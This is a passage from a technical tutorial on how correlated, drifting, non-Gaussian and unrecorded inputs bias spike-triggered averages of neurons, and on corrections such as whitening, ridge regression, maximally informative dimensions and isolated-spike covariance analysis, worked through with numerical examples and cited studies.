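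Feedback and autocorrelation can both affect the average input after a spike. If the experimenter generated the stimulus in advance, the neuron can't have influenced it, so any effect comes from autocorrelation. If the input was recorded, measuring its autocorrelation can't separate the two, because feedback contributes to it. In the simulated network, feedback made neurons fire in bursts, which kept their inputs correlated for longer. A better test is to make the neuron fire at random times by injecting brief pulses of current. These spikes have no systematic relation to the earlier input, so if the average input still changes after them, the spikes caused the change.

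### Where the correlation comes from

The covariance matrix $C$ shows how two inputs vary together, but not why. It is symmetric, so it can't show whether one input influences the other or the reverse. The cause doesn't matter for the filter, because $C\mathbf{w}$ is the same whatever produced $C$, but it matters a great deal for predicting the effect of an intervention.

The table below again uses the filter (1, −0.5) and the correlation 0.8. The average is (0.6, 0.3) in every row, and the last two columns give the change in the weighted sum when someone raises one input by 1 from outside.

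| Why the inputs are correlated | Raise the first input | Raise the second input |
|---|---|---|
| A common driver moves both | +1 | −0.5 |
| The first input drives the second | +0.6 | −0.5 |
| The second input drives the first | +1 | +0.3 |

When a third source drives both inputs, changing one input doesn't change the other, so the effect on the output depends only on the direct weight of the input that was changed. The average is then misleading about both the filter and the effect of intervening on either input. It still accurately describes what accompanied the spikes, so it could help predict them as long as the third source keeps driving the inputs in the same way.

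Lepperød, Stöber and colleagues (2023) simulated a case of this in *Inferring causal connectivity from pairwise recordings and optogenetics*. Optogenetics makes neurons fire by shining light on them. In the simulation, the light reached neurons A and B, but only B had a connection to a third neuron, C. The usual analysis compares the spike times of two neurons, much as a triggered average compares spikes with an input. It found a connection to C from A as well as from B. The experimenter controlled the light but used it to intervene on A and B together, so the experiment could show that the light made C fire, but not which of the two neurons was responsible.

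In this example, the recording included both neurons. Most experiments record only a small fraction of a brain's neurons, so the input that actually drives a cell may be missing from the data. A recorded input that shares a driver with the missing one will then appear in its place.

Timing alone can't show that one neuron drives another, because a shared input can also make them fire in a consistent order. Burak, Lewallen and Sompolinsky (2009), in *Stimulus-dependent correlations in threshold-crossing spiking neurons*, modelled two neurons that receive the same fluctuating input and fire when it rises past a threshold. The neuron with the lower threshold tends to fire first, because the rising input reaches that threshold sooner. If the input has passed through two filtering stages with time constants of 10 milliseconds, and the thresholds differ by a fifth of a standard deviation, their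 formula gives a most likely gap of 1.2 milliseconds, which could be mistaken for a synaptic delay. An average of the earlier neuron's activity, triggered on the later neuron's spikes, would have a sharp peak just before the spike even though the two cells are not connected.

The order remained when Burak and colleagues gave each neuron private noise as large as the shared signal. It was much weaker in integrate-and-fire neurons that fired in rapid bursts, where a spike from one cell could fall before or after the nearest spike from the other. The order returned when those neurons fired isolated spikes.

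**One input causing another.** In the second and third rows of the table, the average's entry for the input that drives the other equals the full effect of intervening on that input. This entry is 0.6 for the first input in the second row and 0.3 for the second input in the third. It includes both the input's direct effect on the unit and its effect through the other input. So an input that directly inhibits the unit but appears excitatory in the average may make the unit fire more when raised, if it excites the unit strongly enough through the other input.

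The conclusion about the filter is still wrong, because the direct weight is −0.5. Lepperød and colleagues similarly distinguish a neuron's direct influence on another from its *effective connectivity*, which is how much one extra spike in the first neuron changes the second's chance of firing through all routes in the network. They regard recovering the direct influence from the effective connectivity as an unsolved problem.

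The average is more misleading for the input that the other one drives. When the first input drives the second, the second has an entry of 0.3 in the average, although raising it reduces firing. Anatomy or an intervention is needed to determine the direction of influence, and therefore which of the two cases applies.

Over an hour of recording, an electrode may shift, an animal may tire, and many signals may drift slowly up or down together. Suppose an input averages 1 in the first half of a recording and 3 in the second, while the neuron's firing rate goes from 10 to 30 spikes per second for some other reason. Within each half, the input and the spikes are unrelated. The mean input over the whole recording is 2, but three quarters of the spikes fall in the second half, so the mean input before a spike is 2.5. The STA is the difference, 0.5, at every point in the window, both before and after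 the spike.

Here the input has no weight, so $C\mathbf{w}$ would be zero. The average differs from zero because the neuron's firing rate changed independently of its inputs, which the linear-nonlinear model doesn't allow for. If all the recorded signals drift, all of them will appear to be related to the spikes. Drift therefore invalidates any conclusion about which input matters or when. Even as a description of what accompanied the spikes, the average mostly reflects which part of the session they occurred in. A broad, nearly constant offset on both sides of the spike is a warning sign of drift. Subtracting the mean of each half separately would remove the offset in this example, but a drift only slightly slower than the real effect is harder to separate.

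This is a familiar problem in recordings from animals. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* lists movement of the recording probes as one cause of slow drift, which can produce apparently significant "nonsense correlations" between unrelated signals. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* concerns neurons thought to represent how much reward an animal expects from an action. That expectation changes slowly as the animal learns. A firing rate that wanders at random also changes slowly, and standard tests classified too many neurons with such rates as representing the expected reward.

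### Why more data does not help

Correlation between inputs biases the spike-triggered average. Collecting more spikes reduces the error from chance, but the average still converges to the wrong value.

If the unit with the filter (1, 0) fires whenever its first input exceeds 1, and the correlation between the inputs is 0.9, its STA is (1.53, 1.37). With 100 spikes, the 98 per cent confidence limits lie 0.23 on either side of the baseline, so the second input's average is already far outside them, even though that input has no effect on firing. A longer recording makes the false conclusion that the second input matters look better supported, because with 10,000 spikes the limits shrink to 0.023 and the second entry settles closer to 1.37. For the filter (1, −0.8) with a correlation of 0.8, the inhibitory input's average would settle closer to zero as the recording grew longer.

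In their simulated visual neuron, Sharpee and colleagues weighted each photograph by the exact probability of a spike instead of waiting for spikes to occur. This was equivalent to an infinitely long recording, so it removed sampling error, but the average was still too broad.

*The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* describes a similar contrast in simulations of a whole fly brain. When unobserved activity affects both neurons under study, ordinary regression gives a biased estimate of the connection between them. An alternative method that uses only the variation caused by the experimenter's light stimulation approaches the true value as data accumulates, but very slowly. Its remaining error comes from chance, so collecting more data is worthwhile.

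Drift can produce either a real correlation or an accidental one. If a single cause, such as the animal's alertness, moves both the input and the firing rate, their correlation is real and will persist however long the experiment lasts. If the two drift independently, they may still rise together by chance. *Response outcome gates the effect of spontaneous cortical state fluctuations* explains that two randomly fluctuating signals will generally appear correlated unless there are enough independent samples of each. A longer recording removes this kind of error, but extra spikes within the same hour don't. If each swing of the drift lasts 20 minutes, an hour contains only about three independent samples, even if the neuron fires 100,000 times.

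## Correcting the average for correlated inputs

Correlation between Gaussian inputs multiplies the filter by the covariance matrix $C$. An experimenter who has recorded the inputs can measure $C$, and can therefore undo the multiplication:

$$C^{-1}\,\text{STA} \;\propto\; C^{-1}C\mathbf{w} = \mathbf{w}$$

The result is called the whitened average because an equivalent procedure first transforms the inputs to be uncorrelated and have equal variance, like white noise, and then averages them. According to Lesica and colleagues, physiologists have applied the correction to responses to natural stimuli in many brain areas.

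For two inputs with variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, the inverse is

$$C^{-1} = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\rho \\ -\rho & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Take the unit with the filter (1, 0) that fires whenever its first input exceeds 1, and let $\rho$ be 0.9. Its STA, to more decimal places than before, is (1.525, 1.3725). The two entries of the whitened average are

- first input: (1.525 − 0.9 × 1.3725) / 0.19 = 1.525
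- second input: (1.3725 − 0.9 × 1.525) / 0.19 = 0

The calculation subtracts from each input's average the part that the other input predicts. Nothing remains for the second input, so its weight is correctly zero. The correction also recovers the inhibitory input that vanished from the average when the filter was (1, −0.8) and the correlation was 0.8. The average in that case was proportional to (0.36, 0), and whitening turns it back into (1, −0.8).

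### Whitening as linear regression

The whitened average is also what one gets by fitting a straight line to the spikes. Let $r_t$ be the number of spikes in bin $t$ and $\bar r$ its mean, and look for the weights $\mathbf{k}$ that minimise the squared error

$$\sum_t \big(r_t - \bar r - \mathbf{k}\cdot\mathbf{x}_t\big)^2$$

At the minimum, the errors must be uncorrelated with every input, because otherwise a small change in that input's weight would reduce them. This gives $E[\mathbf{x}\,r] = C\mathbf{k}$. The left-hand side averages the windows, counting each one as often as the cell fired after it, so it equals $\bar r$ times the STA. Hence

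$$\mathbf{k} = \bar r\; C^{-1}\,\text{STA}$$

The unit in the example fires in 15.9 per cent of bins, so its regression weights are (0.242, 0). A straight line describes a unit with a sharp threshold poorly, but for Gaussian inputs the weights still point along the filter. Meyer, Williamson and colleagues (2017) review this and many other ways of estimating filters in *Models of Neuronal Stimulus-Response Functions*. They note that if a neuron's mean response is linear, regression gives an unbiased estimate whatever the distribution of the inputs.

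Each regression weight describes how the output varies with one input while the other inputs in the regression stay fixed, whereas in the raw average those other inputs vary with it.

### What the correction costs

Rounding the STA in the example to (1.53, 1.37) before whitening it gives (1.56, −0.04) instead of (1.525, 0), so rounding errors of at most 0.005 become errors of about 0.04. Chance errors grow in the same way, because whitening divides a small difference between two similar numbers by $1-\rho^2$.

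The error variance of each weight is $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times what it would be with uncorrelated inputs. Matching the old precision takes that many times as many spikes. The table gives the 98 per cent confidence limits for 100 spikes:

| Correlation | Error variance (uncorrelated = 1) | Limits with 100 spikes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | ±0.23 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | ±0.53 |
| 0.99 | 50 | ±1.65 |

The true whitened average is (1.525, 0) in every row. At a correlation of 0.99, even the value for the input that causes every spike falls within the limits, so 100 spikes are too few to show that this input has any weight of its own.

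When the correlation is 0.99, the recording still determines the sum of the two weights precisely, because the inputs nearly always rise and fall together. With 100 spikes, the standard error of the sum is 0.1. The standard error of the difference between the weights is 1.4, because only the rare moments when the inputs diverge provide information about it. When the correlation is 1, the inputs never diverge and $C$ has no inverse. The filters (1, 0), (0, 1) and (5, −4) then produce identical spikes, so no analysis of the recording can distinguish them.

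With more than two inputs, the error variance of an input's weight depends on how well all the others together predict that input. If they predict 95 per cent of its variance, the error variance is 20 times larger than if the inputs were uncorrelated. This happens easily with a single input recorded over time. If its autocorrelation has a time constant of 20 milliseconds, as in the earlier example of smearing, the neighbours on both sides of a one-millisecond bin predict 95 per cent of the variance in that bin. With ten-millisecond bins, they predict about 54 per cent, and the error variance is only 2.2 times larger. Finer bins therefore make the whitened average much noisier, and a physiologist who doesn't need the resolution is better off with wider bins.

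In photographs, neighbouring pixels are so similar that the fine differences between them have very little variance. Whitening divides by that variance, so it greatly magnifies chance errors in the fine detail of the estimated filter. Park and Pillow (2011), in *Receptive Field Inference with Localized Priors*, simulated a neuron with a smooth filter of 100 weights, shaped as a central bump with a dip on either side. They stimulated it with 2,000 samples of Gaussian noise with correlations like those of natural scenes. Fine-grained noise badly corrupted the whitened average, even though every assumption behind the method held.

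### Ridge regularisation

A common remedy adds a constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal of $C$ before inverting it:

$$\mathbf{k}_{\text{ridge}} \;\propto\; (C + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\text{STA}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. This is ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. The $\lambda$ term makes little difference where the inputs vary a lot, but where they hardly vary, it keeps the division from amplifying the noise and also pulls the estimate towards zero.

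*Matching Pursuit Analysis of Auditory Receptive Fields' Spectro-Temporal Properties* describes $\lambda$ as moving the estimate between two extremes. At zero it is the fully whitened average, and as $\lambda$ grows it returns to the raw average. The bias that whitening removed returns with it. For the filter (1, 0) and a correlation of 0.9, the estimates are as follows, with each one rescaled so that the first weight is 1:

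| $\lambda$ | Second weight (true value 0) | Error variance (raw average = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 4.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 1.1 |
| very large (raw average) | 0.90 | 1 |

For this unit, ridge adds more error than it removes. With 100 spikes, setting $\lambda$ to 0.1 reduces the typical chance error in the second weight from 0.15 to 0.11 but introduces a systematic error of 0.31. Ridge helps when there are hundreds of weights and few spikes, as with most natural stimuli, because the chance errors are far larger than the systematic error.

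Researchers usually choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation, estimating the filter from one part of the recording with several values of $\lambda$ and keeping the value that best predicts the spikes in another part. The value that predicts best may not give the most accurate weights. When two inputs nearly always move together, sharing the weight between them hardly affects the predictions, so cross-validation has little power to detect the error. In simulations, where the true filter is known, unlike in a real cell, researchers can instead choose the $\lambda$ that brings the estimate closest to it. *Second Order Dimensionality Reduction Using Minimum and Maximum Mutual Information Models* did this to give a competing method its best possible result.

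Meyer and colleagues explain that the bias fades in long recordings if the penalty stays the same size while the total squared error grows with the data. In the formula above, this means making $\lambda$ inversely proportional to the length of the recording.

The ridge penalty treats every weight alike, but other penalties build in more specific assumptions about the filter. In Park and Pillow's simulation, a method that favoured few nonzero weights failed to recover the filter's smoothness, and one that favoured smoothness added false ripples at the edges. Their own method favours filters confined to a limited region of space and time and a limited range of frequencies. On recordings from the retina and the visual cortex, its error rates were several times lower than those of standard methods. A weakness of all these methods is that part of the estimated filter's shape comes from the penalty,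 so a smooth estimate from a method that favours smoothness is weak evidence that the neuron's filter is smooth.

### Inputs that are not Gaussian

Whitening removes the effect of correlation, but inputs can depend on each other in other ways. Suppose that $x_1$ is Gaussian with variance 1 and that

$$x_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1^2 - 1) + \text{noise}$$

where the noise is independent of $x_1$ and has a variance of 0.5. The second input then has mean 0 and variance 1, and its correlation with the first is exactly zero, because it rises equally whether $x_1$ is very high or very low. If the unit fires whenever $x_1$ exceeds 1, its STA is (1.53, 0.76). The second input has no weight, yet its average is half as large as the first input's. Whitening changes nothing, because $C$ is already the identity matrix.

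The derivation of $C\mathbf{w}$ fails here because it assumes that anything uncorrelated with the weighted sum $u$ is also independent of $u$, which is safe only for Gaussian inputs. In the example, $x_2$ is uncorrelated with $u$ but tends to be high when the unit fires.

If the unit's response were linear, the two halves of the relationship would cancel. High values of $x_1$ would raise the firing rate while $x_2$ was high, low values of $x_1$ would lower it by the same amount while $x_2$ was also high, and the average for $x_2$ would be zero. The error therefore requires both non-Gaussian inputs and a nonlinear response. Sharpee and colleagues derived this for inputs that are only slightly non-Gaussian, with a probability density equal to a Gaussian one times $e^{\varepsilon H(\mathbf{x})}$. To first order in $\varepsilon$, the whitened average is

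$$C^{-1}\,\text{STA} \;\propto\; a\,\mathbf{w} \;+\; \varepsilon\, E\big[\big(g(u) - u\,E[g'(u)]\big)\,\nabla H\big]$$

where $a$ is a constant, $u$ is scaled to have variance 1, and $\nabla H$ is the list of slopes of $H$ along each input. The inner bracket is what remains of the response $g$ after subtracting a straight line through it. For a linear $g$ only a constant remains, and the second term is zero. Otherwise the error grows with the curvature of the response and with $\varepsilon$.

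The inputs don't strictly have to be Gaussian. The wider condition, given by Meyer and colleagues, is that some linear transformation makes the input distribution spherically symmetric. Photographs don't satisfy this condition either.

Sharpee and colleagues measured the size of the error with their simulated visual neuron, which fired when the weighted sum of a photographic patch, plus some noise, passed a threshold of 1.84 standard deviations. They computed the average from exact spike probabilities, so it had no sampling error, and then whitened it. The overlap between the result and the true filter was 0.14, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, so the estimate was about 82 degrees off.

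They then repeated the test with Gaussian noise that had the same covariance matrix as the photographs, and whitening recovered the filter. This rules out the strength of the correlations as the explanation. In a third test, they kept the photographs but increased the neuron's internal noise to about six times the signal, which blurs the threshold until the response is practically linear, and whitening worked again. This wouldn't help in a real experiment, because a neuron that noisy would give a poor STA and whitening would magnify its errors.

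### Maximally informative dimensions

Sharpee and colleagues proposed a method called maximally informative dimensions, which avoids averages. It searches for the direction along which the inputs before spikes differ most from the usual inputs, counting any difference, not just one in the mean.

1. Choose a candidate filter $\mathbf{v}$ and compute the weighted sum $x = \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{s}$ for every window.
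2. Make one histogram of these sums for all windows, $P(x)$, and another for the windows before spikes, $P(x\mid\text{spike})$.
3. Measure the difference between the histograms as

$$I(\mathbf{v}) = \int P(x\mid\text{spike})\,\log_2\frac{P(x\mid\text{spike})}{P(x)}\,dx$$

4. Adjust $\mathbf{v}$ to increase $I$, and repeat until it stops rising.

$I(\mathbf{v})$ is the information, in bits, that one spike carries about the weighted sum. In a linear-nonlinear model with one filter, spikes depend on the input only through $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{s}$, so no direction can have a higher $I(\mathbf{v})$ than $\mathbf{w}$. This holds for any distribution of inputs.

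The unit with the filter (1, 0) and a correlation of 0.9 shows how this differs from averaging. The information is 2.7 bits along the first input and 1.7 bits along the second. The second value is large for an input with no weight, but the search rejects that direction because the first input gives more information.

With about 50,000 spikes from the simulated visual neuron, the estimated filter had an overlap of 0.92 with the true filter, compared with 0.14 for whitening. The simulated auditory neuron's raw averages had differed between English and Russian speech, but its estimated filters from the two languages matched each other and the true filter almost perfectly. A change in this kind of estimate between two sets of stimuli is therefore better evidence than a change in the STA that the neuron itself has adapted.

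The method also extends to several filters. Sharpee and colleagues tested this on a simulated complex cell, whose STA is zero. The best single direction carried only about 60 per cent of the information in a spike. Because natural images are strongly correlated, even a randomly chosen direction often carried as much, so a high value alone doesn't identify a filter. Two directions carried about 90 per cent, which matched the two true filters within the error of the estimate. These percentages are fractions of the total information in a spike, which can be measured separately by showing the same stimuli many times.

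All these tests used simulated neurons that fitted the model behind the method. Real neurons may not meet its assumptions. Williamson, Sahani and Pillow (2013), in *The equivalence of information-theoretic and likelihood-based methods for neural dimensionality reduction*, proved that the standard version of the method is identical to a maximum-likelihood fit of a linear-nonlinear model, so it finds the filter and the function $g$ that make the recorded spikes most probable. The model assumes Poisson spiking, in which each spike is independent of the others once the stimulus is fixed.

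Real neurons often violate this assumption, and the method can then miss the most informative direction because it uses only the inputs that accompanied spikes. If a cell fires in 80 per cent of bins, its silences are rarer and more informative than its spikes. Williamson and colleagues therefore derived versions for other kinds of spiking, including one for bins that contain at most one spike, which also uses the silences.

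The search can also get stuck at a direction that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so Sharpee and colleagues let it occasionally accept a worse direction. The histograms need a lot of data when there are several filters. Meyer and colleagues calculate that four filters with 25 histogram bins each would require 390,625 numbers. Williamson and colleagues reduce this requirement by restricting the shape of $g$, which makes it feasible to use more filters.

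### Spike-triggered covariance with strongly correlated inputs

When the stimuli are Gaussian, spike-triggered covariance can find several filters with less computation. Aljadeff and colleagues showed that strong correlations in the stimuli make the method miss real filters, although in theory multiplying the directions it finds by $C^{-1}$ corrects for correlation. They also found a simple way to prevent most of these misses.

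The trouble comes from a single direction, which physicists call the coherent mode, along which all the pixels of an image patch brighten and darken together. It is roughly the patch's overall brightness. In one set of natural image patches of 16 by 16 pixels, the variance along this direction was about 10 times the next largest and about 100 times the average.

The chance error in a variance is proportional to the variance itself, and with 329 spikes it is about 8 per cent. If the average variance is 1, the variance of the coherent mode is about 100, and its chance error is about 8. But a filter along a direction of average variance can lower the variance there by at most 1. The extreme eigenvalues from randomly shifted spike trains, which set the threshold for significance, therefore reflect chance errors in overall brightness, and the effect of a real filter is too small to pass that threshold.

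Aljadeff and colleagues simulated this case with one filter, 1,189 images and 329 spikes. The test found no significant directions, but the recording did contain evidence of the filter, because the variance along the true filter before spikes was far lower than random spike times could explain.

Whitening the stimuli before the analysis seems an obvious solution, since it gives every direction the same variance. It didn't help in the simulations. One has to estimate the variances from the same limited data, and after whitening, errors in the directions with small variance cause as much trouble as the coherent mode did before. Aljadeff and colleagues instead proceed as follows:

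1. Find the coherent mode, which is the eigenvector of $C$ with the largest eigenvalue.
2. Subtract from every stimulus its component along that direction.
3. Run the significance test on what is left.
4. For each significant direction, restore its component along the coherent mode, using the matching eigenvector from the original analysis.
5. Multiply by $C^{-1}$ to remove the effect of correlation.

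The fourth step matters because a neuron's filter may well include overall brightness. Without it, the estimate would always lack that component.

In a simulated neuron with two filters, the correction reduced the number of spikes needed to find both filters by a factor of about 10. A theoretical estimate based on the ratio of the two largest variances had predicted a factor of 17.8. The researchers attribute the difference to features of their simulation that the theory simplified. By the same estimate, also removing the direction with the second-largest variance would have reduced the number by at most another factor of 1.4, and could have discarded part of the signal. With the correction, the correlated stimuli required less data than white noise that made the neuron fire at the same rate.

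They also recorded from 22 ganglion cells in salamander retinas, using Gaussian noise with the covariance of natural images. The standard analysis found an average of 1.1 significant directions per cell, with none for a third of the cells, and the corrected analysis found an average of 4.6. The number rose in 21 of the 22 cells, and neither analysis found any in the remaining one. In one cell the number rose from one to six, and the new directions looked like small spots, which probably correspond to subunits within the area of the image that the cell responds to.

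Nobody knows the true number of filters in these cells, so the higher count does not prove that the corrected answer is better. It is credible because the extra directions in the simulations matched known filters. When there are few spikes, however, removing the coherent mode may also hide a filter that consists mostly of overall brightness. In the simulations, this was no longer a problem once there were more than about 1.3 spikes per input value. For smaller recordings, Aljadeff and colleagues suggest combining the directions significant before the correction with those significant after it.

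### An unmeasured common driver

All of these corrections assume the recording includes every input that matters. Even when it does, the results can be wrong if the model doesn't fit the system. In *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, Das and Fiete (2020) tested sophisticated methods for inferring a network's connections from the activity of its neurons. They gave the methods unlimited data from every cell, so there were no hidden inputs and no sampling errors. The methods still tended to report connections between neurons that were highly correlated but not connected.

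A method with the right model would attribute such a correlation to the actual paths through the network, much as whitening attributes the second input's average to the first. Das and Fiete found that this fails when the model differs from the network's true dynamics, as it always will to some extent in a real brain. They suggest that suppressing the network with a simple external drive while recording might reduce the error.

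A missing input causes a more basic problem. Let a hidden source $z$ fire a unit whenever it exceeds 1, and let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be two noisy copies of $z$ that have no effect on the unit. Each copy has a correlation of 0.8 with $z$, and their noise is independent, so their correlation with each other is 0.64. The whitened average depends on which of the three an experimenter records:

| Recorded | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $z$ |
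|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ only | 1.22 | – | – |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0.74 | 0.74 | – |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 1.53 |

With $z$ in the recording, whitening gives the right answer. Without it, both copies appear to excite the unit.

For Gaussian inputs, one can write the error down exactly. Let $\mathbf{w}_r$ and $\mathbf{w}_h$ be the filters for the recorded and the hidden inputs, $C_{rr}$ the covariance matrix of the recorded inputs, and $C_{rh}$ the covariances between recorded and hidden ones. Then

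$$C_{rr}^{-1}\,\text{STA}_r \;\propto\; \mathbf{w}_r + C_{rr}^{-1}C_{rh}\mathbf{w}_h$$

The second term attributes the hidden inputs' effects to the recorded inputs that predict them, so it also distorts the estimated weights of recorded inputs that do have an effect. Suppose a recorded input has a weight of −0.5, and a hidden input has a weight of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with it. The whitened average for the recorded input is then proportional to −0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3, so an inhibitory input looks excitatory. *Omitted Variable Bias in GLMs of Neural Spiking Activity* (Stevenson, 2018) showed that the same kind of bias affects generalised linear models, a widely used family of regression models for spikes.

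The error term contains $C_{rh}$ and $\mathbf{w}_h$, and the recording has no information about either, so switching to a better method doesn't help. If an experimenter records only $x_1$, the chance of a spike rises smoothly with $x_1$, because $z$ tends to be high when $x_1$ is high. A second unit, which $x_1$ drives directly through a noisy threshold, could have exactly the same chance of a spike at every value of $x_1$. Maximally informative dimensions and maximum likelihood would fit both units with the same filter and predict their spikes equally well. Only an intervention on $x_1$ would separate them, since raising it would make the second unit fire more and leave the first unchanged. *Predicting how and when hidden neurons skew measured synaptic interactions* makes the same point about whole networks, where several different circuits can produce the same activity in the recorded neurons.

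A driver can also be partly hidden if the recording measures it badly. Suppose the recording of the first input in the earlier example, where the unit has the filter (1, 0) and the inputs have a correlation of 0.9, also contains measurement noise with a variance of 0.25. The whitened average becomes proportional to (0.43, 0.51). The second input now has the larger weight, even though it has no effect on the unit, because it tracks the first input more closely than the noisy measurement does.

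Besides unrecorded neurons, *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* lists signals from the rest of the body and movement of the brain during imaging as hidden drivers in the fruit fly brain. This movement affects many measurements at once.

Some researchers add unobserved variables to their models and estimate them along with the weights. This can improve predictions, but *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* notes that there has been little work on whether it removes the systematic errors. Soudry, Keshri and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient "Shotgun" Inference of Neural Connectivity from Highly Sub-sampled Activity Data*, instead propose changing the experiment to record many small groups of neurons briefly, one after another. Estimating the covariance matrix only requires recording each pair of neurons together at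 some point, so in principle one can assemble it from these recordings without recording the whole network at once. A driver that is missing from every group still remains hidden.

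## How earlier spikes distort the average

Even with white noise, a neuron's earlier spikes can distort the average, and the linear-nonlinear model leaves them out. In *What causes a neuron to spike?*, Agüera y Arcas and Fairhall examined how much this matters in the leaky integrate-and-fire model. They knew its filter exactly, so they could compare it with what the analysis recovered.

### How a reset cuts off the filter

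If an integrate-and-fire neuron resets to its resting voltage after each spike, its voltage above rest is

$$u(t) = \frac{R}{\tau}\int_0^{\Delta} e^{-s/\tau}\, I(t-s)\,ds$$

where $s$ is how long ago the current arrived and $\Delta$ is the time since the last spike. The weights are still exponential, but the reset wipes out the effect of any current older than that spike. In the simulations $\tau$ was 10 milliseconds. Current from 8 milliseconds ago then normally has 45 per cent of the weight of current arriving now, but if the neuron fired 5 milliseconds ago, it has none.

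The neuron therefore has a family of filters, each the same exponential cut off at a different point. The STA mixes these filters and also reflects the inputs that led to previous spikes. When Agüera y Arcas and Fairhall drove the model with Gaussian white noise, the STA was not exponential, and even its tail decayed at the wrong rate.

Spike-triggered covariance should find one direction for a neuron with one filter, but here the number of significant directions kept growing as the researchers analyzed more spikes, and none of them was the neuron's exponential filter. Each possible interval since the last spike contributes its own filter, so together the filters span the entire input space.

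A reset can hide a unit's memory of earlier inputs from the STA, as a simpler unit shows. The unit receives an input of 1 or 0 with equal probability in each time bin, counts the 1s, fires when the count reaches 2, and starts again from zero. Every input since the last spike has the same weight. The input in the bin of the spike is always 1, so the STA there is 0.5, but in every earlier bin the STA is exactly zero. A 1 in the previous bin may raise the count from 0 to 1, which makes a spike possible in the current bin. It is just as likely to raise the count from 1 to 2, which fires the unit one bin early and rules out a spike in the current bin, so the two effects cancel.

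### What the average still measures

The zeros do not describe the filter accurately, but they correctly predict that switching one earlier input from 0 to 1 would not change the average chance of a spike now.

Hong, Lundstrom and Fairhall (2008), in *Intrinsic gain modulation and adaptive neural coding*, derived a related result for Gaussian white noise:

$$\frac{\partial \log f}{\partial I_0} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\int_0^\infty \text{STA}(s)\,ds$$

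Here $f$ is the firing rate, $I_0$ the mean current and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise. The area under the STA gives the proportional change in firing rate when the mean current rises slightly. Hong and colleagues derived this for linear-nonlinear models and confirmed it in simulations of two more-realistic neurons at low firing rates. They did not investigate the effect of earlier spikes.

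With Gaussian white noise, the STA still measures how a small current added in any one time bin would change the average chance of a spike, for any neuron. Adding a current $\varepsilon$ shifts the Gaussian distribution of the current $x$ in that bin, which multiplies the probability of each window by about $1 + \varepsilon x/\sigma^2$. The mean chance of a spike therefore changes by a fraction $\varepsilon\,\text{STA}/\sigma^2$. This includes any effect the added current has by causing or preventing earlier spikes. The STA of an integrate-and-fire neuron is therefore a poor estimate of its filter but an accurate measure of this average effect. The measure holds only for the noise level of the experiment, because different noise would change how often the neuron resets.

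### Isolated spikes

To recover the filter, Agüera y Arcas and Fairhall kept only spikes that followed at least 75 milliseconds of silence. By then, the exponential has decayed to less than 0.1 per cent of its peak, so the last reset cuts off almost none of it.

Selecting these spikes creates a new problem, because a long silence also carries information about the input. If we keep only the counting unit's spikes that follow exactly ten silent bins, exactly one of those bins contained a 1, since a second would have fired the unit. The mean input in each bin is therefore 0.1 instead of the usual 0.5, and the spike-triggered average is −0.4. The inputs now look inhibitory, although each 1 moves the unit closer to firing. In the integrate-and-fire simulation, the silence also lowered the average current by a constant amount, and the average was still not exponential after the researchers subtracted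 that amount.

They turned to the covariance of the isolated spikes, which again gave many directions, or modes. But the effects of silence and those of the spike should occupy different parts of the window. Any moment in a long silence is statistically like any other, so modes due to silence should extend all the way through it. Modes due to the spike should be confined to the time just before it. The procedure was as follows:

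1. Apply spike-triggered covariance to the isolated spikes, using a window of 65 milliseconds before the spike.
2. For each eigenvector, calculate how much of its energy (the sum of its squared values) lies between 65 and 45 milliseconds before the spike. The true filter has decayed to about 1 per cent of its peak by then.
3. Keep the eigenvectors with almost no energy there.

Exactly two modes passed this test, and the first was the exponential filter.

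The rejected modes looked like waves during the silence, and their oscillations changed frequency as the spike approached, ending in a sharp feature at the spike. Someone looking only at the last few milliseconds could easily have mistaken them for additional filters. These modes neither cause nor prevent spikes, although their eigenvalues were negative, which people often read as a sign of suppression. Subtracting the covariance of long silences wouldn't have removed them, because the silence just before a spike differs statistically from the silence in the middle of a long gap.

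The researchers used up to millions of simulated spikes but found that the important effects were clear after about 10,000. Real experiments can often collect this many, though using only spikes that follow a long gap can require much longer recordings. If a neuron fired at random times at 20 spikes per second, about 22 per cent of its spikes would follow a gap of at least 75 milliseconds, and collecting 10,000 of them would take 37 minutes. At 50 spikes per second, only about 2 per cent would qualify, and the recording would take more than two hours. The method also does not show how the stimulus and earlier spikes combine to produce the spikes it discards.

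Pillow and Simoncelli (2003), in *Biases in white noise analysis due to non-Poisson spike generation*, proposed a method that keeps every spike. In their model, the stimulus passes through an unknown filter, whose output drives an integrate-and-fire neuron. At each spike, the leaky sum of this output since the previous spike must equal the threshold. For a given leak, this is a linear equation in the filter's weights, so least squares can estimate the weights if the recording has more spikes than weights. The method then searches for the leak that fits best. About 2,000 spikes were enough to recover a simulated filter with 32 weights. The method needs far less data than discarding spikes does, but it relies on the integrate-and-fire model being approximately right for the cell.

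### The threshold-crossing mode

The second mode in the isolated-spike analysis was a sharp peak, almost entirely within the last 5 milliseconds before the spike. It arises because the voltage must reach the threshold from below, so the incoming current must exceed the current leaking out as the voltage crosses. The voltage must also have stayed below the threshold throughout the silence, which rules out many inputs that would have fired the neuron earlier and spreads the peak over a few milliseconds.

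Agüera y Arcas and Fairhall do not count the second mode as part of the cause of the spike. A neuron that has been silent must approach its threshold from below, so anyone who can follow the filtered current already knows when the neuron will fire, and the second mode adds nothing to the prediction. It does help reconstruct the stimulus from the spikes, because the current was probably high just before each spike. Some version of this mode should appear in every recording, because every spike follows at least a brief silence.

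It can distort the STA even without a reset. Burak and colleagues calculated the STA for a neuron that simply fires whenever its filtered input rises past a threshold $\theta$:

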